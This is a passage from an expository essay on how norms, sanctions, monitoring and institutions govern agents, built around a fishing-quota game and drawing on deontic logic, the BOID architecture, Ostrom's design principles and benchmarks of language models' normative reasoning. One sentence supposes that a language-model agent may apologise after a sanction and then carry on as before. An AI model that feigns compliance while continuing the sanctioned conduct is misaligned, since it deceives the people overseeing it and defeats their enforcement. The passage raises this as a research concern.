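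1. The boat ought to stay under its quota: O(*s*).
2. It ought to be that if the boat stays under, it files no report: O(*s* → ¬*r*).
3. If the boat does not stay under, it ought to file a report: ¬*s* → O(*r*).
4. The boat does not stay under: ¬*s*.

The first two statements give O(¬*r*), because in every ideal situation the boat stays under the quota and so files nothing. The last two give O(*r*). The standard logic does not allow an act to be both obligatory and forbidden, so four statements that any harbour master would accept are inconsistent. Writing the two conditionals in the same form does not help, because one of the four statements then follows from another. For instance, if the third becomes O(¬*s* → *r*), it follows from the first, which would mean that the quota alone creates a duty to report.

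*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists several families of solutions from the past fifty years. One makes obligation relative to a condition, so that O(*r* | ¬*s*) means that reporting is best among situations where the boat has exceeded its quota. Another separates the obligations in time, so that the quota binds the boat until the violation and the duty to report binds it afterwards. Timing cannot resolve every case, though. Suppose there ought to be no dog, and there ought to be a warning sign only if there is a dog. When there is a dog, the ban and the duty to put up a sign apply at the same time.

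*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) notes that an obligation still holds after it has been violated. The logic it uses for these cases therefore has two kinds of "ought", one for what should ideally be the case and one for what should be done now that a violation has occurred. A boat with 30 tonnes aboard can then be both in breach of the quota and under a duty to report.

### Making violation impossible or making it costly

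A fishery can make it impossible to break the quota, for instance with a winch that locks when the hold reaches the limit. Researchers call this regimentation. Or it can leave boats free to exceed the quota and sanction those that do. Balke and colleagues compare a platform gate that opens only for a valid ticket with a train that anyone can board but where inspectors check tickets. They add that, strictly, a determined passenger can still break the gate. In the quota game, regimentation deletes the overuse row and column, so mutual restraint is the only outcome left. A sanction keeps every action available but changes the payoffs.

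Regimentation suits prohibitions better than obligations. A lock can stop a boat from fishing, but it is much harder to make the boat file an honest report without taking over its decisions, which would end its autonomy. Sanctions can support both kinds of norm, but they depend on inspectors, who may miss violations, make mistakes or be obstructed by offenders.

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a rule nobody can break is not a norm. On this account, norms are tools for influencing agents that make their own decisions, by giving them goals they might never have had otherwise. Guilt and blame presuppose that the agent could have done otherwise. A boat whose winch is locked to prevent fishing has not obeyed a norm, and it will resume fishing as soon as the lock fails. Balke and colleagues agree that the idea of a norm makes little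 sense where violation is impossible, but they also list "regimented norms" as the simplest type, so usage in the field is not settled.

The dispute is partly about the meaning of words. Someone who only wants to conserve fish may reasonably prefer the lock, but in an open system, where other people build the boats, it may be impossible to install one.

### From another agent's goal to obedience

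Suppose boat A wants to catch as much as it can and the fishery wants A to keep its catch under 20 tonnes. Castelfranchi asks how the fishery's goal can come to govern A's behaviour while A remains autonomous, and answers in stages.

The basic process is goal adoption, in which agent A comes to have a goal because it believes that another agent, B, has that goal. Adoption is occasionally altruistic, but it is often instrumental, as when Adam Smith's baker supplies our dinner to earn an income, or when A leaves fish for B because B will lend it nets in return. It can also be cooperative, when both agents need the same result and cheating would defeat the cheat's own purpose.

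In adhesion, B also wants A to adopt the goal, and A does so partly for that reason. A boat that leaves some fish because it notices B's needs has adopted B's goal, but it adheres to a request only if it leaves them because B asked.

A quota, however, applies to a class of agents, such as all licensed boats. In generalised adoption, A believes that the goal applies to every member of the class, recognises itself as a member, and derives a goal for its own conduct. Since A has adopted the general goal, it also wants the other boats to comply. If B lands 30 tonnes, A is disappointed as well as surprised, and may blame B. Agents that accept a norm therefore tend to monitor others' compliance unofficially.

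All of this could still rest on fear, pity or profit. A obeys the quota only if it adopts the goal because it recognises the authority behind the norm. Castelfranchi gives the example of a pregnant passenger on a bus who claims a seat as her right. Someone who gets up out of pity, for two dollars, or because the bus has reached their stop frees the seat without acknowledging the right. A does not have to understand what the norm is for. A child may brush its teeth because its mother requires it, knowing nothing about decay, and an obedient boat would keep to the quota even if it thought the stock survey was wrong.

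Castelfranchi accepts the uncomfortable consequence that agents who obey in this way may be unable to tell whether a norm serves the common good or only the people who made it. If the "fishery" were a cartel of sellers restricting supply, the same mechanism would make its members obey.

An agent that has adopted a norm's goal may still drop it. The goal may conflict with another norm or with something the agent wants more. The agent may also decide that it does not belong to the class the norm applies to after all, or find that it cannot comply. Obedience does not always involve deliberation. Drivers stop at a red light out of habit and think about the rule only when, for example, an ambulance behind them needs to get through.

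Sanctions are secondary in this account. They mainly communicate that the act was wrong, which helps agents internalise the norm. Castelfranchi calls it a paradox that people use punishment to teach each other to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment. The effort can be worthwhile, because internalised norms need much less surveillance, and an agent can hardly hide its violations from itself. These claims are theoretical, and the paper does not test them. Guilt and self-blame are also features of human psychology that a software agent lacks unless someone builds in a substitute.

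### Settling a conflict between obligation and desire

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presents the design of an agent that has to resolve such conflicts. The agent has four components, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each consists of conditional rules. Desires are the agent's internal motives and obligations its external ones, while intentions carry over from earlier decisions. The components' order of precedence defines the type of agent. Of the 24 possible orders, the paper considers only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires overrode its beliefs would be thinking wishfully. A "social" agent ranks obligations above desires, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse.

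Imagine a boat with 19 tonnes aboard and more fish in sight. Its rules are:

- Obligation: with 19 tonnes aboard, stop.
- Obligation: after fishing on, report the excess.
- Desire: with more fish in sight, fish on.
- Belief: stopping and fishing on exclude each other.

The agent begins with a set of observations and adds the conclusions of its rules to the set one at a time, in order of precedence. It can apply a rule if the rule's condition is already in the set and the set does not contradict the conclusion. After each addition, it goes back to its beliefs to work out what follows.

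A social boat applies the first obligation and adds "stop". Its beliefs then add "do not fish on", which blocks the desire, and the boat goes home. A selfish boat begins with the desire and adds "fish on". Its beliefs then add "do not stop", which blocks the first obligation. But the condition of the second obligation now holds, and nothing contradicts its conclusion, so the boat overfishes, breaking the primary norm, and then reports itself, as the contrary-to-duty norm requires. If it also had a desire to conceal the excess, it would apply that desire before the second obligation.

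Even a social agent can violate an obligation. If the boat had already committed to delivering 25 tonnes and was of the "stable" type, which ranks earlier intentions above everything except beliefs, it would keep fishing.

This simple procedure does not look ahead. Broersen and colleagues borrow the case of Al, who has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris and must tell Bob if he decides not to do Bob's. This duty arises only once Al has decided against Bob's task, but the prospect of looking unreliable may be a good reason to do it after all. The full architecture therefore works out several complete sets of consequences before it selects one. The selfish boat might then stop to avoid having to report. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) later extended the design in *BOID* with a fuller treatment of anticipation.

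The simple version of the architecture ranks whole components, so a social agent puts its most trivial obligation above its strongest desire. More importantly, the designer sets the ranking, so the architecture shows how an agent with given priorities obeys but doesn't explain why anyone would give it those priorities.

### Norms that arrive as text

The designer of a BOID agent can point to the quota rule and its place in the ranking. A language-model agent managing the same boat would read the quota as a sentence in its instructions, perhaps next to a request from the owner for a profitable season. Its training would already incline it towards some kinds of conduct. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes this as a move from rules that a reasoning engine processes directly to norms that are implicit, contextual and linguistic. Nobody can inspect the model to see how it ranks the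 quota against the owner's request.

The change has advantages. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a norm-capable agent should identify the relevant norms, detect violations, and decide whether to comply based on the consequences. This is close to Castelfranchi's list. Language models might do all this in varied social situations without anyone translating each norm into logic.

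*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on elementary deontic inferences. Most did poorly at inferring that an obligatory act is permitted, yet they tended to accept the logically equivalent inference that an act which is not permitted is not obligatory. Wording explains part of this inconsistency. Given the premise that people must look after their health, OpenAI's GPT-4o did not conclude that they "can choose to" do so, which is a fair reading of the English. GPT-4o also answered 94% of the problems correctly when their content agreed with common sense, but only 72% when it did not. An agent with that weakness might be least reliable with norms that it would not have guessed. But the tested models date from 2024, and with one worked example of each inference pattern, GPT-4o's overall score on the deontic task rose from 84% to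 97%.

Small models can also mistake one kind of norm for another. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a system that turns institutional policies into formal rules, Mistral 7B classified 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. A fishing agent that made this mistake could interpret "boats may land up to 20 tonnes" as an order to land 20 tonnes. A much simpler statistical classifier, trained on rules from the same collection, was more accurate overall than Mistral 7B (90% versus 87%).

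Long rulebooks present a different problem, because the relevant provisions are scattered. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard tax cases, scoring 44.4%. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), stored the law in a file that models could search instead of putting all of it in the prompt. GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% on the hard tax cases, while a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning effort set to none, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what leading systems can do now. But they show that an agent's conduct can depend on how it gets access to the same norm, which was not a concern when designers wrote the rules into the agent.

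All these tests measure whether a model can work out what a norm requires or permits. A model could get every answer right and still break the norm, or follow it for reasons unrelated to its authority.

Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that the older research cannot settle such questions, because its definition of norm emergence presupposes a mechanism that the experimenter has built into the agents. With language models, as with animals, the mechanism may be unknown. They propose identifying norms from behaviour first and looking for the mechanism afterwards. They count a regularity as a norm if community members' reactions to conformity and non-conformity maintain it, or once did, and if similar communities could have settled on a different one. They also recommend studying what agents do rather than what they say, since a language-model agent may apologise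 in response to a sanction and then carry on as before.

This proposal makes norms easier to find among unfamiliar agents, but it would not count a written quota that every boat has always ignored as a norm. The normative tradition would call that quota a norm that nobody follows. The behavioural tests also don't distinguish a boat that obeys for fear of a fine from one that obeys out of respect for the rule, a distinction Castelfranchi's account was designed to make.

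### Why obedience would survive

A game theorist could accept everything so far and still object that neither goal adoption nor BOID has anything to keep obedient agents from disappearing after a few seasons. Suppose boats meet in random pairs to play the quota game once, and nine in ten always obey. The obedient boats average 2.7, while the rest, which overuse, average 4.6. Overuse earns more whatever the proportions, so if owners replace agents that earn less with copies of agents that earn more, obedience will disappear.

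Castelfranchi's account contains a partial reply. Agents that have adopted a norm for the whole group also want others to follow it, and may punish those who don't. Suppose each obedient boat responds to a partner's overuse by giving up 0.5 to make the partner lose 4. A boat that overuses then gets 1 whether its partner is obedient or not. If *p* is the proportion of obedient boats, an obedient boat averages 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 when *p* is above 3/7. Obedience can therefore persist where it is already common, but it cannot spread from a few boats.

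But the problem with Ullmann-Margalit's sanctions arises here too, because a boat that leaves the punishing to others saves 0.5 every time it meets an offender. Castelfranchi holds that the group also expects its members to blame offenders, so the norm's followers feel bound to punish as well. This extends the disposition to obey without explaining how it survives competition. The objection succeeds on that point, and Boella and van der Torre themselves turned to game theory to model how agents and normative systems respond to each other. The objection does not affect the account of what obedience is and how it differs from fear of a fine.

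Artificial agents can also acquire the disposition in training, before they enter the fishery, so it need not improve their payoffs there. Anagnou and Salge argue that language models act as though certain things mattered to them because they learned from text by people who cared about those things, and because developers rewarded responses that people liked. They cite a 2026 experiment in which models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Although the models were not rewarded for agreeing, five of the six showed a social kind of conformity, siding more with their peers when, for instance, the ballot was named instead of secret.

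A trained disposition of this kind can persist after the rewards stop, but it is still subject to selection because owners decide which model to run and what to tell it. An owner who expects a payoff of 5 from overuse and 3 from restraint can instruct an obedient agent to ignore the quota, or replace it with one that will.

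## The institutional view of rules, monitoring and enforcement

An owner will replace a rule-following fishing agent with one that overfishes only if overfishing is more profitable, and institutional economists study what makes it so. In their view, cooperation depends on shared rules, and on somebody with the means and motive to enforce them. Shared rules let agents know what to expect from each other and lower the cost of their dealings. Two fishing agents cannot stop overfishing from earning more than restraint on open water, but a harbour authority can change what their owners end up with by weighing catches and fining offenders.

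### Uncertainty and transaction costs

In his 1990 book *Institutions, Institutional Change, and Economic Performance*, North argued that people create institutions to reduce the uncertainty of dealing with each other. The parties to an agreement have to find out what they are getting, then police and enforce the agreement. The costs of doing this, called transaction costs, can be high enough to prevent exchanges that would benefit everyone involved.

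The quota game leaves out the costs of monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 2 a season more to each boat than mutual overuse, but if A's owner has to spend 2.5 a season following B to count its catch, the agreement leaves A worse off than mutual overuse would. A harbour scale and a public register may do the same job for much less, especially in a larger fleet. If ten boats each checked all the others, they would make 90 checks a season, whereas the harbour would need only ten weighings.

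Traders who know each other can often do without such arrangements, as the Antwerp diamond dealers do, because a cheat loses future business. North was more interested in trade among strangers, where a cheat can move on to the next partner and people need a third party to enforce agreements. Artificial agents that can come back under a new name create the same problem from the start. In North's account, people with bargaining power tend to write formal rules to suit themselves, so institutions do not necessarily benefit everyone. For example, the owner of the largest fishing fleet might obtain a quota that ruins the owners of small boats.

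### Institutions as game forms

The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave the phrase "rules of the game" a mathematical meaning. His Nobel prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), separates a game from its game form, which lists the actions open to each player and the physical outcome of every combination of actions. Adding the players' preferences turns the game form into a game. "A lands 30 tonnes, B lands 18 and 52 remain in the water" is an outcome, while the values of 5 and 0 that the owners attach to it are payoffs. Legislators can change the game form directly, but they can change the payoffs only through it. A fine changes the outcome "A lands 30 tonnes" to "A lands 30 tonnes and pays" without changing the owners' preferences.

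Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and works back to a game form that will produce it when the players pursue their own ends. The Nobel committee's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007), describes a mechanism as a communication system in which the participants' messages, true or false, jointly determine the outcome. The designer usually doesn't know what the participants want, and they may gain by lying about it. In the 1950s, the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that people charged for a public good according to how much they say they want it will understate their interest, and he suspected that every decentralised scheme would have this flaw. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard found a way around it in 1977, at least if one accepts their scheme as decentralised. Participants send numbers that need not describe their preferences, and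 with three or more participants the equilibria are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, is a game form that gives bidders a reason to be honest. Suppose a harbour authority wants to give a spare licence to the boat that values it most. Each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Boat A values the licence at 8. If A bids 6 and B bids 7, A loses a licence it could have had for 7, missing a gain of 1. If A bids 10 and B bids 9, A wins but pays 9 for something worth 8. Whatever B bids, A can never do better than by bidding 8, so it need not guess B's value. If winners paid their own bids, A would have to bid below 8 to gain anything, and how far below would depend on its guess about B.

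This argument assumes that everyone follows the auction's rules. In practice, A could pay B to stay away, or win and then refuse to pay. An auctioneer who opens bids of 8 and 5 could claim that the second was 7.9. Hurwicz calls such moves illegal strategies, and he calls the game that includes both legal and illegal strategies the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when the illegal strategies are less attractive than the legal ones. Hurwicz therefore rejects the common claim that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. In an equilibrium of the legal game, no player gains by switching to another legal strategy, but a player may still gain by cheating. Enforcement is only part of what Hurwicz calls implementation, which also requires money, information and staff. For example, a fishing quota cannot work without a survey of the fish stock, even if every fisher complies.

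### Ostrom's design principles

Hurwicz's designer stands outside the game. Ostrom studied fishers, farmers and herders who had written their own rules, some of which had lasted for centuries. Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, recalls looking for particular rules that the long-lived systems had in common and finding none, because the rules varied so much from place to place. The 1990 book *Governing the Commons* instead listed eight more general features, which Ostrom called design principles:

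| Principle | How a fishery might satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only licensed boats may fish, in waters marked on a chart. |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to costs | The quota follows the local stock survey, and boats that land more pay more towards it. |
| A say for those affected | The owners can vote to change the quota. |
| Accountable monitors | The owners hire the inspector or weigh each other's catches. |
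| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small fine, and a third costs the licence. |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An owner can contest a weighing at the harbour the same day. |
| Recognition by outside authorities | The government does not challenge the owners' right to set a quota. |
| Nested layers | Harbours that share a stock also belong to a regional body. |

Ostrom called the list speculative and asked others to test it. One team studied nine small irrigation systems in Burkina Faso and Niger and found that average performance correlated highly with conformity to the principles. Another researcher compared two oil fields that the same company, Arco, had developed on indigenous land. The arrangements in Alaska satisfied all the principles, and the local community received about 3.2% of what the government and the resource owners earned. In Ecuador, the arrangements satisfied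 none of them for the first decade, and the community received less than 1% of the government's share alone. But Alaska and Ecuador also differ in many other ways, including their legal systems, which may also explain the gap. The irrigation study has a similar weakness, because villagers who already trust each other may find it easier both to maintain their canals and to satisfy the principles.

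The principles do not specify which quota to set. Ostrom says they are not blueprints and treats every rule change as an experiment, because nobody can work out the effects of every possible combination of rules. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, is wary of the word "design" because it suggests that analysts can give communities unbiased advice. Ostrom also accepts the pessimistic prediction for some cases. Where many boats from around the world fish the open ocean, with little communication and no common rules, she expects most crews to act selfishly.

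### A grammar of institutions

Researchers need a standard way of writing rules down to compare them across places. Crawford and Ostrom proposed one with five parts in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), and Ostrom reprinted an expanded version in 2005. The *attributes* specify whom the statement applies to. The *deontic* is "must", "must not" or "may". The *aim* is the action or outcome, and the *conditions* specify when and where the statement applies. The *or else* is the penalty for breaking it. A statement without attributes applies to everyone in the group, and one without conditions applies at all times and places. A permission ("may") creates an effective right only if another rule gives somebody the duty to respect it. Crawford and Ostrom's example is the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which turned a permission to vote into a right by giving the United States government the duty of ensuring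 that African Americans could vote.

A quota can take three forms in this grammar:

- **Shared strategy:** Licensed boats land less than 20 tonnes each season.
- **Norm:** Licensed boats *must* land less than 20 tonnes each season.
- **Rule:** Licensed boats must land less than 20 tonnes each season, *or else the inspector fines them 8*.

Boats with a shared strategy land less than 20 tonnes because each thinks it prudent, given what it expects of the others. The deontic turns this into an obligation, and the "or else" adds an official penalty. (Crawford and Ostrom use "norm" more narrowly than most writers on normative systems, who would count both the second and the third statements as norms.)

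An "or else" makes a statement a rule only if the group chose the penalty collectively, another norm or rule authorises or requires somebody to impose it, and somebody has the job of watching for violations. A notice threatening fines in a harbour without inspectors is therefore not a rule. Nor is the grim strategy from the repeated quota game, which Crawford and Ostrom classify as a shared strategy because no boat has a duty to carry out its threat.

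*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that Crawford and Ostrom's criterion does not separate norms from rules cleanly. Apart from routine behaviour, people can expect some unpleasant consequence for breaking almost any standard, if only guilt or a neighbour's disapproval, and they often don't know the official penalty. The paper proposes ranking sanctions by seriousness. Crawford and Ostrom can reply that their criterion concerns where the penalty came from, and nobody voted for the neighbour's disapproval. In an artificial system, a programmer can usually look up a penalty's origin. But an agent that doesn't know about a fine cannot be responding to it, so the objection is a good one if the question is why agents comply.

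The grammar represents guilt and disapproval as "delta parameters", which are amounts added to an agent's payoff when it obeys a norm or rule and subtracted when it breaks one. Each can be internal, such as pride or guilt, or external, such as a better or worse reputation. A shared strategy has no delta parameters because it carries no obligation.

### The quota game with a fine

Suppose an inspector detects overuse with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*. An agent that cares only about its average payoff then loses *pF* whenever it overuses:

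| | Restrain | Overuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − *pF* |
| **Overuse** | 5 − *pF*, 0 | 1 − *pF*, 1 − *pF* |

Restraint is the better reply to restraint if 3 > 5 − *pF*, so the expected fine *pF* must exceed 2. It is the better reply to overuse if 0 > 1 − *pF*, so *pF* must exceed 1. The expected fine therefore determines which game the boats are playing.

If *pF* is below 1, overuse still dominates. Both boats overuse and pay fines, so an expected fine of 0.8 leaves each with 0.2 instead of 1. A weak fine therefore leaves the boats worse off than no fine, unless the money comes back to them in some way.

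If *pF* lies between 1 and 2, the dilemma becomes a hawk-dove game, in which each boat does best by doing the opposite of the other, like the two robots at the charging point. With an expected fine of 1.5, a boat that overuses alone gets 3.5 and its restrained partner gets 0, while mutual overuse gives each −0.5. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each restrains itself with probability *pF* − 1, here one half, and averages a payoff of 1.5. The boats would then already be in equilibrium, so an authority that saw overuse fall by half would be wrong to expect a further fall under the same policy.

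If *pF* exceeds 2, restraint is dominant, and both boats receive 3 without paying anything. An inspector who catches one offender in ten needs a fine of more than 20, and one who catches one in four needs more than 8. The fine must be larger if the inspector also fines innocent boats with probability *q*, because restraint then carries an expected fine of *qF*. The condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 2, which no fine can satisfy if innocent boats are fined as often as guilty ones.

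Now let each agent have an internal cost *d* of breaking the rule, which it bears even if nobody finds out. Overuse then brings 5 − *d* − *pF* against restraint and 1 − *d* − *pF* against overuse, so restraint is dominant if

*d* + *pF* > 2.

With *d* = 1.5, an inspector who catches one offender in ten needs a fine only slightly above 5. An external cost *e*, such as a bad reputation, arises only if somebody detects the violation, so the condition becomes *d* + *p*(*F* + *e*) > 2. Crawford and Ostrom derive a condition of the same form for their own prisoner's dilemma, although they also count the rewards of obeying. Their internal cost differs from Bicchieri's *k*, which depends on the victim's loss and always leaves mutual overuse as an equilibrium. An agent bears *d* whatever the other boat does, so a *d* above 2 would secure restraint without a fine.

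The calculation treats *d* and *pF* as independent, but weak enforcement may lower both. Crawford and Ostrom cite the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that rulers can rarely afford enough inspectors unless most people comply willingly, and that people who see cheats go unpunished begin to feel like suckers.

### Paying and guarding the monitor

The probability of detection depends on inspectors, who have their own interests. The title of Hurwicz's Nobel lecture comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, enforcement requires an infinite number of guards.

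Crawford and Ostrom show that compliance depends heavily on how inspectors are paid. Inspectors on a fixed salary gain nothing by inspecting. Inspectors rewarded for each offender they catch earn nothing once all fishers comply, so they stop inspecting and overuse becomes attractive again. Such inspectors can reduce overuse but never eliminate it. If the penalties are too small to deter anyone, these inspectors can make a good living while every fisher overuses the fishery every season. Full compliance requires either fishers whose internal costs outweigh the gain from overuse, or inspectors who feel obliged to inspect even when there is nobody to catch.

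Hurwicz calls people of the second kind "intervenors". They sympathise with the rules and have the power or standing to restrain corrupt guards below them. Hurwicz thinks they are rare but do exist. Some enforcement needs no guards, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Hurwicz adds that elections can help even without intervenors. Hurwicz's evidence for all this is "casual empiricism", the observation that many rules work tolerably well.

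Powers, Ekárt and Lewis (2018), in *Modelling enduring institutions*, ask when selfish agents would monitor others. In their model, the members of a group decide whether to contribute to a common pool and whether to monitor others, and members copy those who earn more. In the first version, a voluntary tax pays the monitors. This creates another social dilemma, because everyone benefits equally from the monitoring whether or not they pay the tax. Selfish agents therefore don't pay, so monitoring stops, and contributions to the pool stop with it.

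In the second version, the group takes a fixed share of the pool to pay the monitors. Suppose contributing costs an agent 2 and adds 3 to the pool, the fine for not contributing is 8, and inspecting one agent costs 1. If we ignore the small part of its own contribution that an agent gets back, free-riding is worse than contributing once monitors inspect more than a quarter of the group, because the expected fine then exceeds the cost of contributing (8 × 1/4 = 2). Inspecting a quarter of the group costs 1/4 per member, and a full pool holds 3 per member, so the group must spend more than a twelfth of the pool on monitoring. In general, the share must exceed *mc*/(*as*), where *m* is the cost of an inspection, *c* the cost of contributing, *a* the amount that each contribution adds and *s* the fine. Once everyone contributes, spending more than is needed to deter free-riding is wasteful.

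Getting monitoring started is harder, because an empty pool cannot pay monitors. A group in which no one contributes or monitors will stay that way unless some members first monitor without pay. If each monitor can inspect five others, a twentieth of the group would have to volunteer in this example. The group can set a high share at first, to pay these volunteers sooner, and reduce it later. Powers and colleagues concede that agents that only copy successful agents would never volunteer, and they suggest models in which agents look ahead.

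These results explain why groups that Ostrom studied paid monitors out of common funds. But Powers and colleagues assume that anyone who takes the monitor's pay does the inspections. If an agent took the money and invented its reports, the group would again face Juvenal's question of who guards the guards. Some of Ostrom's communities avoided this problem because their monitoring was a by-product of using the resource. Where farmers take turns to draw water, the next farmer in line has a strong reason to make sure the current one stops on time.

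### Institutions as software

Computer scientists have built institutions of this kind for artificial agents. In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues compare three frameworks. One of them, Electronic Institutions, follows the idea of a rule-governed space most literally. In this framework, designers divide an activity into scenes, such as admission, bidding and payment, and specify which roles may take part in each scene and which messages they may send at each point. Transitions between scenes control which agents can move where, and in what role.

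Each outside agent communicates with the others only through its "governor", a program that belongs to the institution and holds a copy of the rules and the current state of affairs. In a fish auction, a buyer's governor forwards a bid if the auctioneer has opened the bidding. If a seller tries to bid, or a buyer bids during the payment scene, the governor blocks the message and the state of the auction does not change. This mechanism, called regimentation, removes the illegal strategies that consist of sending the wrong message.

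A governor has much less control over events outside the software. Fornara and colleagues note that the word "pay" must match a real transfer of funds, and a boat that lands its fish in another harbour sends no message for a governor to block. ANTE, another of the three frameworks, therefore leaves agents free to break their contracts. It relies on trusted agents to report what happens, and it can raise penalties if agents start exploiting gaps in their contracts. Higher penalties also make contracts riskier to sign, so its designers looked for sanctions that deter violations without driving agents away.

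In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) turned the first six of Ostrom's principles into an executable program written in the Event Calculus, a logic that represents how events make facts begin or cease to hold. Only an agent in the right role has the power to create certain facts. If the agent in the chair declares that a vote has set the limit at 15 tonnes, that becomes the limit, but the same declaration from another member has no effect. Following Ostrom, Pitt and colleagues also arrange the rules in three levels. Operational rules govern who takes what, collective-choice rules govern how members select the operational rules, and constitutional rules govern how they arrive at the collective-choice rules.

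The agents share a resource over a series of rounds. When the resource depends on their own contributions, they first contribute to the pool, then request resources, receive allocations and take what they want, which may be more than their allocation. Contributing nothing is each agent's dominant strategy in a single round. According to a summary by Powers and colleagues, the first three principles were enough for the institution to last the full 500 rounds when all agents complied with the rules. When agents could break them, the institution also needed monitoring, graduated sanctions and ways to resolve disputes. With all six principles, it kept its membership high and the resource sustainable.

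Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for enduring institutions of this kind. A simulation cannot establish this, since other agents or a longer run might give a different result. The experiments do show that the principles work together and are precise enough to run as a program, but not that selfish agents would keep the institution going. As Powers and colleagues point out, such models assume that officeholders perform their duties. In a 2017 follow-up, Pitt and a colleague found that when monitoring used a lot of resources, the institution could run on fewer resources if officials sometimes chose not to apply a sanction.

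### Written rules that nobody follows

Agents often ignore written rules, which makes it hard to see how rules can explain cooperation. For example, most harbour offices have regulations that nobody remembers, and drivers routinely exceed speed limits.

Ostrom distinguishes rules-in-form, which exist on paper, from rules-in-use, which participants know and which affect what they do. Only rules-in-use belong in an explanation of behavior. Some of them exist only in what people say and do, so field researchers have to find them by listening for words such as "must" and then asking who checks compliance and what happens to people who break the rules.

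This answer could make the theory circular, because researchers who counted only the rules that people followed would inevitably find that people follow rules. The grammar avoids this by defining a rule in terms of shared understanding, monitoring and an agreed penalty. A rule can have all three and still fail. Where the expected fine is 0.8, every boat operator may know the quota, pay the fines and still overfish. The quota is a rule-in-use, but the calculation predicts that it won't work. If nobody has ever checked catches against a quota, it is not a rule in this sense, however clearly it is written.

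In an electronic institution, the written rules for messages nearly match the rules followed in practice, because the governors execute the written rules. A gap remains for landings at the harbour, where the quota works only as long as the inspectors turn up and the crews expect them to. Game theorists conclude from such cases that the institution consists of those expectations and that the written text merely describes them.

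## Whether an institution is a rule or an equilibrium

Game theorists use the word "norm" for two things. A norm can be a mechanism, which defines a game. For example, a harbour authority that sets a quota and a fine decides what each boat can do and what the consequences will be. A norm can also be an equilibrium of a game, such as the restraint of two boats that expect to meet again every season. North and Hurwicz wrote about mechanisms, Lewis and Binmore about equilibria. A theory can use both ideas, since the boats' response to a quota and a fine may be an equilibrium of the game the authority set up. But suppose the quota is 20 tonnes and every boat lands 25, year after year, with the inspector's knowledge. Someone who reads the regulations will then disagree with someone who watches the harbour about what the fishery's institution is.

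### Rules that people ignore

A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers. When ten French politicians proposed repealing it in May 2010, nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2015), by the philosophers Hindriks and Guala, uses this law to argue against the view that institutions are just the rules of the game. The ban was a rule, but it had no effect on what anyone wore. A theory that mentions only rules can't explain why people follow some and ignore others.

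Everyone knows about speed limits, unlike the forgotten trouser ban. In many American states the official limit is 65 mph, but many cars travel at up to 75. Hindriks and Guala suggest why this is stable. The police gain little by stopping a car at 67 mph. If they fine every driver well above 75, some of those close to it and nobody below 70, drivers have a reason to stay under about 75, and the police have a reason to leave them alone. Someone watching the traffic would conclude that the limit was 75.

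The economists Greif and Kingston conclude that a rule may help people coordinate, but that people are motivated by how they expect others, including the police, to behave.

The institution is more than the pattern of driving and fining, because a driver who gets a ticket at 72 mph can't plead that the limit is really 75. Hindriks and Guala grant that the codified limit is part of the institution, and that a theory without rules would miss it.

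### Equilibria that are not institutions

Hindriks and Guala begin their case against a pure equilibrium theory with the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is an equilibrium but nobody would call it an institution. Bicchieri would explain this by saying that no normative expectations support mutual defection. Hindriks and Guala say it is because the players have nothing to coordinate. In the one-shot quota game, a boat does best to overuse regardless of what the other boat does, so it need not think about the other boat.

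They say the same about hunting hares in the stag hunt, because a hare hunter is sure of its payoff. This is less convincing, because the choice does depend on expectations. A hunter who expected the others to go after the stag would do better to join them.

Institutions, in their view, solve problems in which agents have to coordinate and could do so in several ways. Their model is a simplified form of private property. Two farmers each decide whether to use a piece of land:

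| | Use | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Leave** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both farmers use the land, they fight and get nothing. If only one uses it, that farmer gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both leave it, they get 1 each. There are two equilibria in which one farmer uses the land, but the farmers are identical and neither has a reason to accept the smaller payoff. If each decides by tossing a private coin, each averages 1, which is no better than never using the land.

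Now suppose they adopt the rule that whoever came first uses the land. A farmer who arrives first half the time averages 1.5. Adding the rule to the table as a third strategy shows why it is stable:

| | Use | Leave | First come |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **Leave** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 |
| **First come** | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

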